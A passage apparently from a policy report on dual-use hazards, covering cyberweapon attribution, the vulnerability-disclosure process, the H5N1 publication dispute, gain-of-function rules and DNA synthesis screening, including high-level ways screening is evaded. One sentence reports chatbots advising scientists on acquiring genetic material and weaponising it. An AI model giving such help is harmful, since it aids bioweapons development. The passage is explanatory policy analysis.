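Code can be misleading evidence of who carried out an attack. The same indictment accused the unit of attacking the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware designed to resemble Lazarus's. An investigator who relied only on matching code could have blamed North Korea.

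#### The leakers

Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. Some observers suspected Russian intelligence, and others suspected an NSA insider. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never accused him of giving files to the Shadow Brokers.

Someone who copies a file can leave the original untouched and wait years before releasing the copy. By then many employees and contractors, as well as intruders, may have had access to the file. Meta's leaker left a traceable link, but the Shadow Brokers made no mistake that has led to public charges.

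### Whether naming the attackers deterred anyone

The charges and sanctions did not stop either government from attacking computers. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, more than 10,000 times what WannaCry had raised. The United States and Britain accused Unit 74455 of attacking thousands of websites in Georgia in October 2019, more than a year after they had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Researchers linked the unit to attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2022.

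Supporters of attribution can answer that neither country has since released a worm that did comparable damage worldwide, but there are other possible reasons. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, so the GRU may have learned that worms are hard to confine to their targets. Exploits as powerful as EternalBlue are rare, and more computers now install updates automatically. With only two attacks and no way to observe what the planners considered, nobody can distinguish between these explanations.

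Deterrence was bound to be difficult because the accused officers are beyond the reach of prosecutors while they stay at home, and North Korea already faced heavy sanctions. Charges may matter more to a programmer who wants to travel or work abroad, and to businesses that might otherwise deal with a front company like Chosun Expo.

Attribution had other uses, such as giving governments a legal basis for sanctions. The EU listed Chosun Expo and a GRU unit when it first imposed sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020. The FBI's account of how the North Korean group worked also helped companies look for it in their own networks. But they did not need to know who had written WannaCry to install the patch against it.

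Blaming a government for a cyberattack can now also determine whether insurers pay the victim, an effect that governments probably did not intend. Merck's insurers refused to pay for the damage from NotPetya, arguing that an attack by Russia's military fell under the policies' exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled the following year. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks.

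### Whether governments should keep flaws secret

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. For years the NSA had left American hospitals, companies and government offices open to an attack it knew how to prevent. Microsoft also had an interest in this argument because it had written the faulty code.

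Defenders of secrecy reply that intelligence agencies need to keep some software flaws secret to spy on hostile governments and terrorists. If the United States reports a flaw, it loses the access that flaw provided, while Russia and China keep the flaws they have found. Each patch also opens a patch gap, the period between its release and its installation, when attackers can use the flaw.

#### What the RAND study found

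Keeping a flaw secret is easier to justify if two parties rarely find the same one. A *zero-day* vulnerability is one that the software's maker doesn't know about, so it has had no days to prepare a fix. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Their data came from a private group that developed exploits.

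The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before somebody made the underlying flaw public. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found and disclosed 0.87 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years.

A rate of 5.7 percent is low for one flaw over one year, but the risk grows with time and with the number of flaws. If the rate stayed constant, a flaw kept for five years would have about a 25 percent chance of being discovered. An agency with 50 independent flaws would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one being discovered within a year. The same rate can therefore justify keeping a particular flaw for a few months and be a reason not to keep a large stockpile.

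RAND's data may not be typical. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, who put an exploit's average life at closer to one year and the maximum at three. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws have a second discoverer within a year. It covered flaws that researchers had reported in popular software such as web browsers, where many people search for the same mistakes. RAND's data also end before AI tools could find many flaws on their own.

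Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a more basic problem with RAND's study, which measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy worry about foreign spies who find a flaw and tell nobody, and those discoveries would be missing from RAND's data.

An agency that considers only the chance of someone else rediscovering a flaw will underestimate the risk of keeping it secret, because others can also get hold of the finished exploit. Someone took EternalBlue from the NSA. An agency can also reveal an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used variants of other NSA tools since at least March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an NSA attack it had observed.

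#### How the United States decides

Years before the leak, the US government already had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose or withhold software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter for the process, partly in response to criticism that attackers had used flaws the government withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

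An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review. Representatives of the intelligence agencies and of departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury then weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying or police work. They try to agree and can vote if they fail. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they must normally review the decision every year. The charter for this process, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, lists the public's interest in cybersecurity as its priority.

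Critics object that the NSA, which has the most to gain from secrecy, also runs the process's secretariat. The charter makes an exception for flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or private companies, so a contract with a seller can stop the government from telling the software's maker about a flaw. The process is also a policy rather than a law, and Andi Wilson, a policy analyst, said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that a president could change it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2017, days after WannaCry, a group of senators introduced a bill to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

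The government has released little about the results of its reviews. In its first public count, it said it had disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. It did not say how many it kept secret that year, so 39 could be nearly all the flaws it reviewed or a small minority. In January 2020, Microsoft thanked the NSA by name for reporting a serious flaw in Windows, something it had not done when it released the March 2017 patch.

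Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage from EternalBlue, but no one can say by how much. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2015, computer owners would have had two years to install the patch instead of two months, and many would have replaced old machines in the meantime. Some owners would still have remained exposed, since thousands of machines lacked the patch even in 2022.

#### What countries agreed at the United Nations

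In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them. Three are relevant to EternalBlue. States should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly. The reporting norm does not expressly oblige a government to report the flaws its own spies find, so the United States can endorse it and still keep some secret.

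No court enforces the norms, and they set no penalty for violations. A later group of experts tried to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, but its talks collapsed on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya. In 2021 all UN members, including Russia and North Korea, accepted a report that reaffirmed the norms. Governments can quote the norms when they accuse another state of an attack, but the accused state can deny responsibility and continue to endorse them.

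## The dispute over publishing bird flu experiments in 2011 and 2012

Flu researchers had more success with a voluntary norm, at least for a year. In January 2012 the leading laboratories agreed to stop one kind of experiment on the bird flu virus H5N1, and nobody has reported that any of them broke the agreement. They made it during a dispute over two unpublished papers, after a US advisory board had asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. The board called its request unprecedented in the life sciences. Both papers appeared in full about six months later.

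### What the two groups had shown

H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, although the true death rate may be lower because mild cases can go unnoticed. Scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals.

Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Researchers use ferrets because flu affects them in some of the same ways it affects people. Relatively few genetic changes were enough, and the two groups found different sets. Neither group designed its experiments to measure how contagious or deadly the new viruses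 were, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

If nature could produce such a virus, health officials had good reason to look for the same changes in infected birds and to prepare vaccines. But somebody might also use the findings to make the virus. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to weigh the benefits against this risk. In statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board raised the possibility of a pandemic deadlier than the Spanish flu of 1918.

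Critics also worried about accidents. If publication led 20 more laboratories to repeat the experiments, a virus could escape from one of them even if everyone involved meant well. A product such as *N* × *m* × *a* × *p* × *D* leaves out accidents because *m* is the share of holders who intend harm.

### Who already knew

Fouchier presented his results in a keynote lecture at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. By his own account in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), he described the data in the lecture but not in full detail. His group submitted its manuscript around the same time, and he consulted NIH staff and colleagues in his research network.

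Editors and referees at the two journals then read the manuscripts, and members of the advisory board read them next. The board had 23 voting members and 18 non-voting government officials, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. *New Scientist* and *Science*'s news service reported on Fouchier's work in November, before the board's decision became public.

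By December, anyone who followed the news knew that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets. A skilled virologist could infer from this alone that the experiment was worth trying. At least several dozen people had the exact changes and methods, but the journals, universities and government could have listed most of those people. The dispute was about whether to publish these details.

### The request to withhold the methods

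The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific genetic changes. It also wanted the authors to better explain the purpose of the research and their safety measures. The government passed the board's advice on to the authors and editors, and made it public on 20 December 2011.

The recommendation was not binding. Under US policy, the government restricts the results of research it funds by classifying them as secret, and it had not classified these. Fouchier also worked outside the United States. The board therefore depended on the journals, which agreed to hold the papers back while officials looked for a solution. Fouchier's group disagreed with the request but sent *Science* a revised manuscript, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* by CIDRAP, a news service at the University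 of Minnesota. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said he recognised the board's motives but considered full details of flu research essential for public health.

Board members also saw the request as a serious matter. Michael Osterholm, one of them, said that scientists regarded censorship as "the ultimate sin of original research".

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made dangerous bird flu viruses more transmissible between mammals, and on work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. MDedge lists signatories from eight countries, including the United States, China, Japan and the Netherlands. NIH and other US agencies promised to observe the pause. The pause applied only to laboratory work and did not settle what to do with the two papers.

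### Why nobody could set up managed access

The board favoured *managed access*, which means giving an artifact or its details only to vetted people under agreed conditions. A laboratory that monitored bird flu in Vietnam, for example, could have asked for the list of genetic changes and promised to keep it secret. The US government said it was working on such a system.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss the papers. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security. They had to work out who would decide which laboratories could receive the full details, how to send the details safely, and whether they would stay secret. They also had to consider different national laws and who would be liable for a leak. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable system in the time available.

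The number of recipients made secrecy especially difficult. If each laboratory had a 99.5 percent chance of keeping the details secret for a year, independently of the others, the chance that none leaked them would be 95 percent with 10 laboratories but only 8 percent with 500. Managed access is therefore better suited to a problem that a few specialists can solve than to worldwide monitoring of a virus.

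Some participants also doubted that leaving out the methods would protect anyone. The groups had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing, though a less experienced attacker might still have needed the full instructions.

Countries where H5N1 circulated had another reason to object. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries would share virus samples and receive benefits such as vaccines in return. If the United States withheld results based partly on those samples, other governments might stop sharing samples. WHO had warned in December that the research must not undermine the agreement.

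Participants at the Geneva meeting favoured full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety. They also extended the research pause and saw no purpose in destroying the altered viruses, which stayed in the two laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that two Americans did not support full publication: Paul Keim, the board's chair, and Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases.

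### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It questioned both authors and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded from Fouchier's data that the changes he described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought the changes did produce such a virus, and that someone could soon misuse the paper. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, because he had worked with less virulent strains. The board would have had to reconsider the majority's approval if either paper had contained enough information to make a virus with both properties.

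They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new evidence, some of it unpublished, that knowing the specific changes could improve monitoring and help officials choose vaccine strains. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also doubted that existing monitoring could detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

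Osterholm later complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result. But the dissenters heard the same speakers and reached the opposite conclusion, so the selection can't fully explain the vote. On 20 April the US government accepted the board's advice and told the journals it supported full publication.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government. EU law requires one for certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States as an export. Fouchier at first vowed to submit it without a licence, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012), but later applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, a week after the US decision.

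Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court as a point of principle for scientific research, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem held that Fouchier's paper needed a licence. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* notes that similar studies in the Netherlands would have needed one too.

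In July 2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains. The court did not decide whether the government had been right to demand a licence.

An export licence has legal force, unlike the advisory board's request, and a government that wants to prevent biological weapons has some reason to require one. Scientists object that officials could block research they don't understand, or delay warnings about an outbreak. A licence also binds only people within the country's jurisdiction, so the Dutch government had no say over Kawaoka's paper.

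### What happened after publication

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 that laboratories could compare with samples from birds and patients. Supporters of publication had this kind of use in mind. Nobody has shown that the two papers helped stop an outbreak, and their contribution would be hard to separate from that of other flu research.

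Nobody has publicly reported an attack based on the papers. An engineered pandemic would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no such attack succeeded. It is weaker evidence that publication was safe, because few people may have wanted to try. Even with the papers, an attacker would need laboratory skills, suitable equipment and biological materials, including synthetic DNA from suppliers that may screen orders.

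### The botulinum gene sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* handled another alarming discovery differently. Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and their colleagues at the California Department of Public Health had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick baby. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis and are among the most poisonous substances known. The researchers' tests suggested that existing antitoxins, the antibodies doctors use to stop botulinum toxins from acting, did not work well against this one.

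The researchers published their findings but withheld the sequence of the toxin's gene, which could have helped somebody produce the toxin. The journal agreed to leave the sequence out until an effective treatment was available. Scientists elsewhere later studied the bacterium and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. An existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence became public.

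The botulinum researchers were in a better position than the flu researchers. They withheld one sequence that very few people had, and other laboratories could work on a treatment without every reader of the journal seeing it. They also said when they would release it, so outsiders could judge whether the secrecy had gone on too long. The board's request in 2011 included no condition for ending the secrecy.

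Other scientists could not fully check the claim of a new toxin type while the sequence was secret, and a false alarm can last longer when fewer people can correct it. Delaying publication until a defence is ready also requires a defence that someone can realistically complete. An antitoxin needs to work for poisoned patients, but a defence against pandemic flu may require vaccines for billions of people. If researchers had withheld the H5N1 methods until enough vaccine was available worldwide, they might have waited indefinitely.

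### How US rules changed

After 2012 the United States concentrated on stopping dangerous experiments before they began. The NSABB had recommended this because reviewers have fewer options once a manuscript exists.

| Date | Measure | Future experiments | Results already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on 15 agents and toxins | Agencies review the risks and can require changes or end funding | Agencies can ask authors to omit details, or classify the work |
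| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for certain work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | No new limits |
| December 2017 | Review framework | A government panel reviews the riskiest projects before funding | No new limits |
| May 2024 | Broader review policy | Universities and agencies review more kinds of research | Risk plans can cover how authors communicate results |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspend or end funding | No new limits |
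| July 2026 | Funding ban | No federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Journals may review manuscripts more strictly |

The 2014 pause followed several laboratory accidents. CDC staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency had accidentally sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers at NIH had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

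NIH lifted the funding pause on gain-of-function research in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review such projects. The panel later approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Critics complained that it deliberated in secret and reviewed only a handful of projects.

In May 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, merged the earlier policies into a broader one that would take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, urged its members to prepare. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace the policy. According to a notice summarised by the University of Maine, NIH then ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such funding elsewhere. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as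 the ability to infect another species.

### The funding ban of 2026

The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) now bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. The ban would almost certainly have covered the bird flu experiments of 2011.

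The new policy lists nearly the same outcomes as the 2012 policy, but it covers any biological agent rather than only 15 agents and toxins, and it leads to a ban rather than a review. If an experiment might produce one of the outcomes, an independent body must first review the plan and confirm that it is not banned research. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

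Unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, the ban does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. It would apply if the scientists asked for federal money to make such an agent in a laboratory. A dangerous design can therefore exist as a file before the review begins.

The policy says little about how to handle dangerous results. It suggests that journals consider stricter review and tells authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. Anyone who already has the two papers from 2012 can still keep and share them.

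The rules are not yet fully in operation. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to create the review body, and until 17 November 2026 (120 days) and 16 January 2027 (180 days) for different versions of their guidance. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The policy's wording worries even some scientists who want stricter control. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

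The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Supporters of the ban answer that better facilities can't eliminate the risk of an accident, while not doing the experiments prevents them from releasing a virus or leading to a dangerous paper.

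The ban applies only to federal funding. Universities that receive such funding must report comparable research paid for by others, but institutions that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. The government has asked officials to explore laws covering privately funded work. Scientists in other countries can continue with their own governments' support.

### Who kept the norms, and why

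Researchers had promised a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. It continued after both papers had appeared, and Fauci asked researchers to extend it while the US government worked out how to review future funding requests, according to Luiggi in *Extended H5N1 Moratorium?*. The participants ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They considered the pause's aims met in some countries and nearly met in others, but said that laboratories should wait in countries, including the United States, where governments had not yet decided on the conditions for such work.

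The pause was easy to support because it was temporary and covered only a small part of flu research. Few laboratories had the skills and secure facilities for these experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A group that secretly carried on would have gained little, because to publish its results it would have had to explain when it did the work. Many of the signatories depended on government money, and the agencies that provided it observed the pause. The researchers probably also hoped to avoid stricter laws. It is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from shared values and how much from these incentives.

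The journals' norm was more fragile. *Science* and *Nature* delayed the papers for months but did not promise to omit the methods permanently. Fouchier observed the pause on experiments, but his threat to ignore the licence requirement also suggests that he did not accept every limit on publishing.

Neither norm could bind people who had not agreed to it. A military laboratory that never publishes does not need a journal's approval, and a private institute may not need government grants. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has no reputation among flu researchers to protect. The pause therefore did much more to reduce the risk of accidents at participating laboratories than the risk of deliberate misuse.

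## The horsepox synthesis and the screening of DNA orders

Someone who wants to start an epidemic can already learn the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus without a controversial new paper. A virus's *genome* is its complete set of genetic instructions, recorded as a string of letters. Scientists published the genome of the smallpox virus in the early 1990s and completed that of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. Anyone can download both from public databases that researchers use to develop tests and vaccines, and nobody could now recall the copies.

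To make a virus from a sequence in a database, a person first has to turn the sequence into physical DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. A supplier can therefore stop a customer who already has the sequence by refusing a dangerous order. This safeguard received more attention after 2018, when researchers in Canada reported building a close relative of the smallpox virus from purchased DNA.

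### Horsepox from a public sequence

Researchers had made smaller viruses this way before. In 2002, a group in New York State caused alarm by reporting that it had made poliovirus without starting from live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts the later reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus by other researchers among the early warnings. But the smallpox genome is about 185,000 letters long, and scientists had thought viruses in its family too large and awkward to make from synthetic DNA.

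Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published their synthesis of horsepox in the journal *PLOS ONE* on 19 January 2018. They used the public sequence of a virus taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. The project cost about $100,000 and took about six months, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, and the wait for the supplier's DNA mainly limited its speed.

Horsepox is not a significant human disease and may be extinct. Its synthesis raised concern about smallpox, whose known stocks are kept under guard in Russia and the United States. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox. Guarding the two stocks is therefore no longer enough to keep smallpox from returning, and most people today have no vaccine protection against it.

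### Whether to publish it

Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, funded the work as a step towards a smallpox vaccine that might have fewer severe side effects than existing ones. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for such a vaccine weak and the business case weaker. The researchers also argued that their result mattered to the agencies responsible for keeping smallpox extinct. That is a good reason to tell those agencies, and perhaps the public, that the synthesis had worked, but a weaker reason to publish the method. The US advisory board had tried to separate methods from conclusions in the bird flu dispute.

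Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the horsepox paper made smallpox technically easier to create and that its benefits did not justify this. Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor at *PLOS ONE*, replied in *Synthetic viruses* that the concern was valid but that the study had not greatly changed the likelihood of smallpox returning. They disagreed mainly about how much risk the paper added. If a capable virologist could already have worked out the method from earlier research, the paper helped only people with less skill, and the added risk depends on how many of them could have used it.

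Epstein and colleagues think many molecular biologists could carry out the published procedure. Sceptics stress *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't fully write down. They also point out that obtaining DNA is only the first step of a complicated process. The work took an experienced poxvirus laboratory six months and $100,000, so those figures are a poor guide to what a beginner would need. Testing the sceptics' view directly would mean watching less experienced people attempt something similar, but a 2004 US law punishes making the smallpox virus without authorisation with at least 25 years in prison.

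AI models may reduce the need for an experienced colleague. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that chatbots had told scientists how to buy genetic material and turn it into a weapon. Such advice is not the same as hands-on practice, but it makes lack of knowledge a less dependable safeguard than it was in 2018.

### What a supplier checks

A customer usually submits a DNA sequence through a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. A company that screens its orders checks both the customer and the sequence. It confirms the customer's name, institution and address, and compares the name with government lists of banned or sanctioned buyers. It also looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job or an unusual request about payment or delivery.

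To screen the sequence, software searches databases for known DNA that resembles the order. In 2010 the US government recommended a "best match" rule, under which the software finds the known sequence most similar to each stretch of the order. It flags the order if that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin and nothing harmless matches equally well. The exception is necessary because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with their harmless relatives. The software also compares the proteins that the DNA would produce, since different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein.

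Newer US rules cover sequences that contribute to disease or poisoning, even if they come from an organism that no law regulates. This catches more hazards, but nobody has a complete list of such sequences, and a complete public list would itself be hazardous. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays confidential and nobody can use the system to read out the list of hazards.

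A flagged customer may be harmless, since vaccine developers routinely order pieces of pathogens. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of DNA suppliers, an expert reviews each flagged order and then accepts it, asks for more information about the customer or refuses it. Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and they ask what it is for. A US supplier that still has doubts should contact the FBI, according to government guidance. IGSC members keep records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace an order after an attack.

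### Missed hazards and false alarms

Software that flags looser matches will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers receive a million orders a year, that 100 of them contain a hazardous sequence, and that an expert needs one hour to review each flagged order, at a cost of $100.

| | Loose matching | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous orders flagged | 99% | 80% |
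| Hazardous orders missed | 1 | 20 |
| Share of harmless orders flagged | 2% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | about 20,000 | about 1,000 |
| Cost of review | about $2 million | about $108,000 |

Loose matching catches 19 more hazardous orders for an extra $1.9 million, or about $100,000 each. That may be worth paying if one of those orders could lead to an epidemic. But loose matching adds about $2 to the average order instead of 11 cents, and only one flag in 200 is correct. With so many false alarms, reviewers may start to approve flagged orders without looking closely.

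The industry argued about this trade-off in 2009. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human reviewers with an automatic check of orders against a preselected, continually updated list of hazards. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough than the screening many companies already did, and after criticism the two withdrew the proposal within months. The pressure to save money has grown since then, because synthesis keeps getting cheaper while the cost of expert reviewers doesn't fall.

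Free software has reduced some of the cost of screening. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated its security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and nobody can measure either well.

### Orders that escape screening

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to order a fragment of the smallpox genome. The fragment was only 78 letters long, and the reporter had consulted scientists to make it as harmless as possible, but the purchase showed how little some suppliers checked. In 2009 five companies announced the IGSC. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but Mehta and Hopkins describe smaller ones as inconsistent. China has no national screening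 rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its standards.

If 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 20 percent chance of avoiding a check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid it every time. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, therefore wants more than wide coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder's targets for 2030: more than 80 percent of companies screen orders and customers, 90 percent of suppliers recognise hazards in realistic tests, and attackers stay uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

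Customers could also divide a sequence among several orders. A supplier can compare a customer's new order with earlier ones, but it can't see what the customer bought from a competitor. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed a clearing house that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. Suppliers would have to share information that customers regard as confidential, and an international version would need cooperation between countries that distrust each other.

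Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees the order. A manufacturer can vet the buyer and build screening into the machine. It has much less control over a machine it sold years ago, which may have changed hands since.

Screening also can't stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, points out that researchers can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering a whole new sequence (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, in Chinese). These gaps weaken screening less for smallpox than for many other pathogens, because smallpox no longer circulates and its known stocks are under guard.

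### The law at the end of 2026

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life science funding | Issued 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | DNA suppliers, including those with private customers | Pending |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
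| European Union | Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025 |

#### The United States

American screening was voluntary for more than a decade. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which would require scientists with federal life science funding to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. The first stage, due on 26 April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 letters. A second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the threshold to 50 and required ways to detect split orders, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

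Nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed the executive order that also restricted gain-of-function research. The order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Meanwhile, suppliers did not know which rules they would have to meet.

Under the new policy of November 2026, a supplier's own assurance that it screens orders is no longer enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set standards and test the screening systems, partly by trying to get dangerous orders past them. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening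 system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Researchers who buy from suppliers that do not comply can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can also count against their institution.

The policy does not directly bind buyers without federal money, who account for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, because federally funded scientists are too large a market to lose and one procedure is simpler than two. A supplier with only private customers does not have this incentive.

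Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still split an order among suppliers, as 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old benchtop machines but doesn't oblige them to. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need the list, but it is in tension with Sentinel Bio's aim of keeping attackers uncertain, because it also shows everyone which companies are missing. A company's absence suggests to an attacker that it might not screen orders, though it may still do so.

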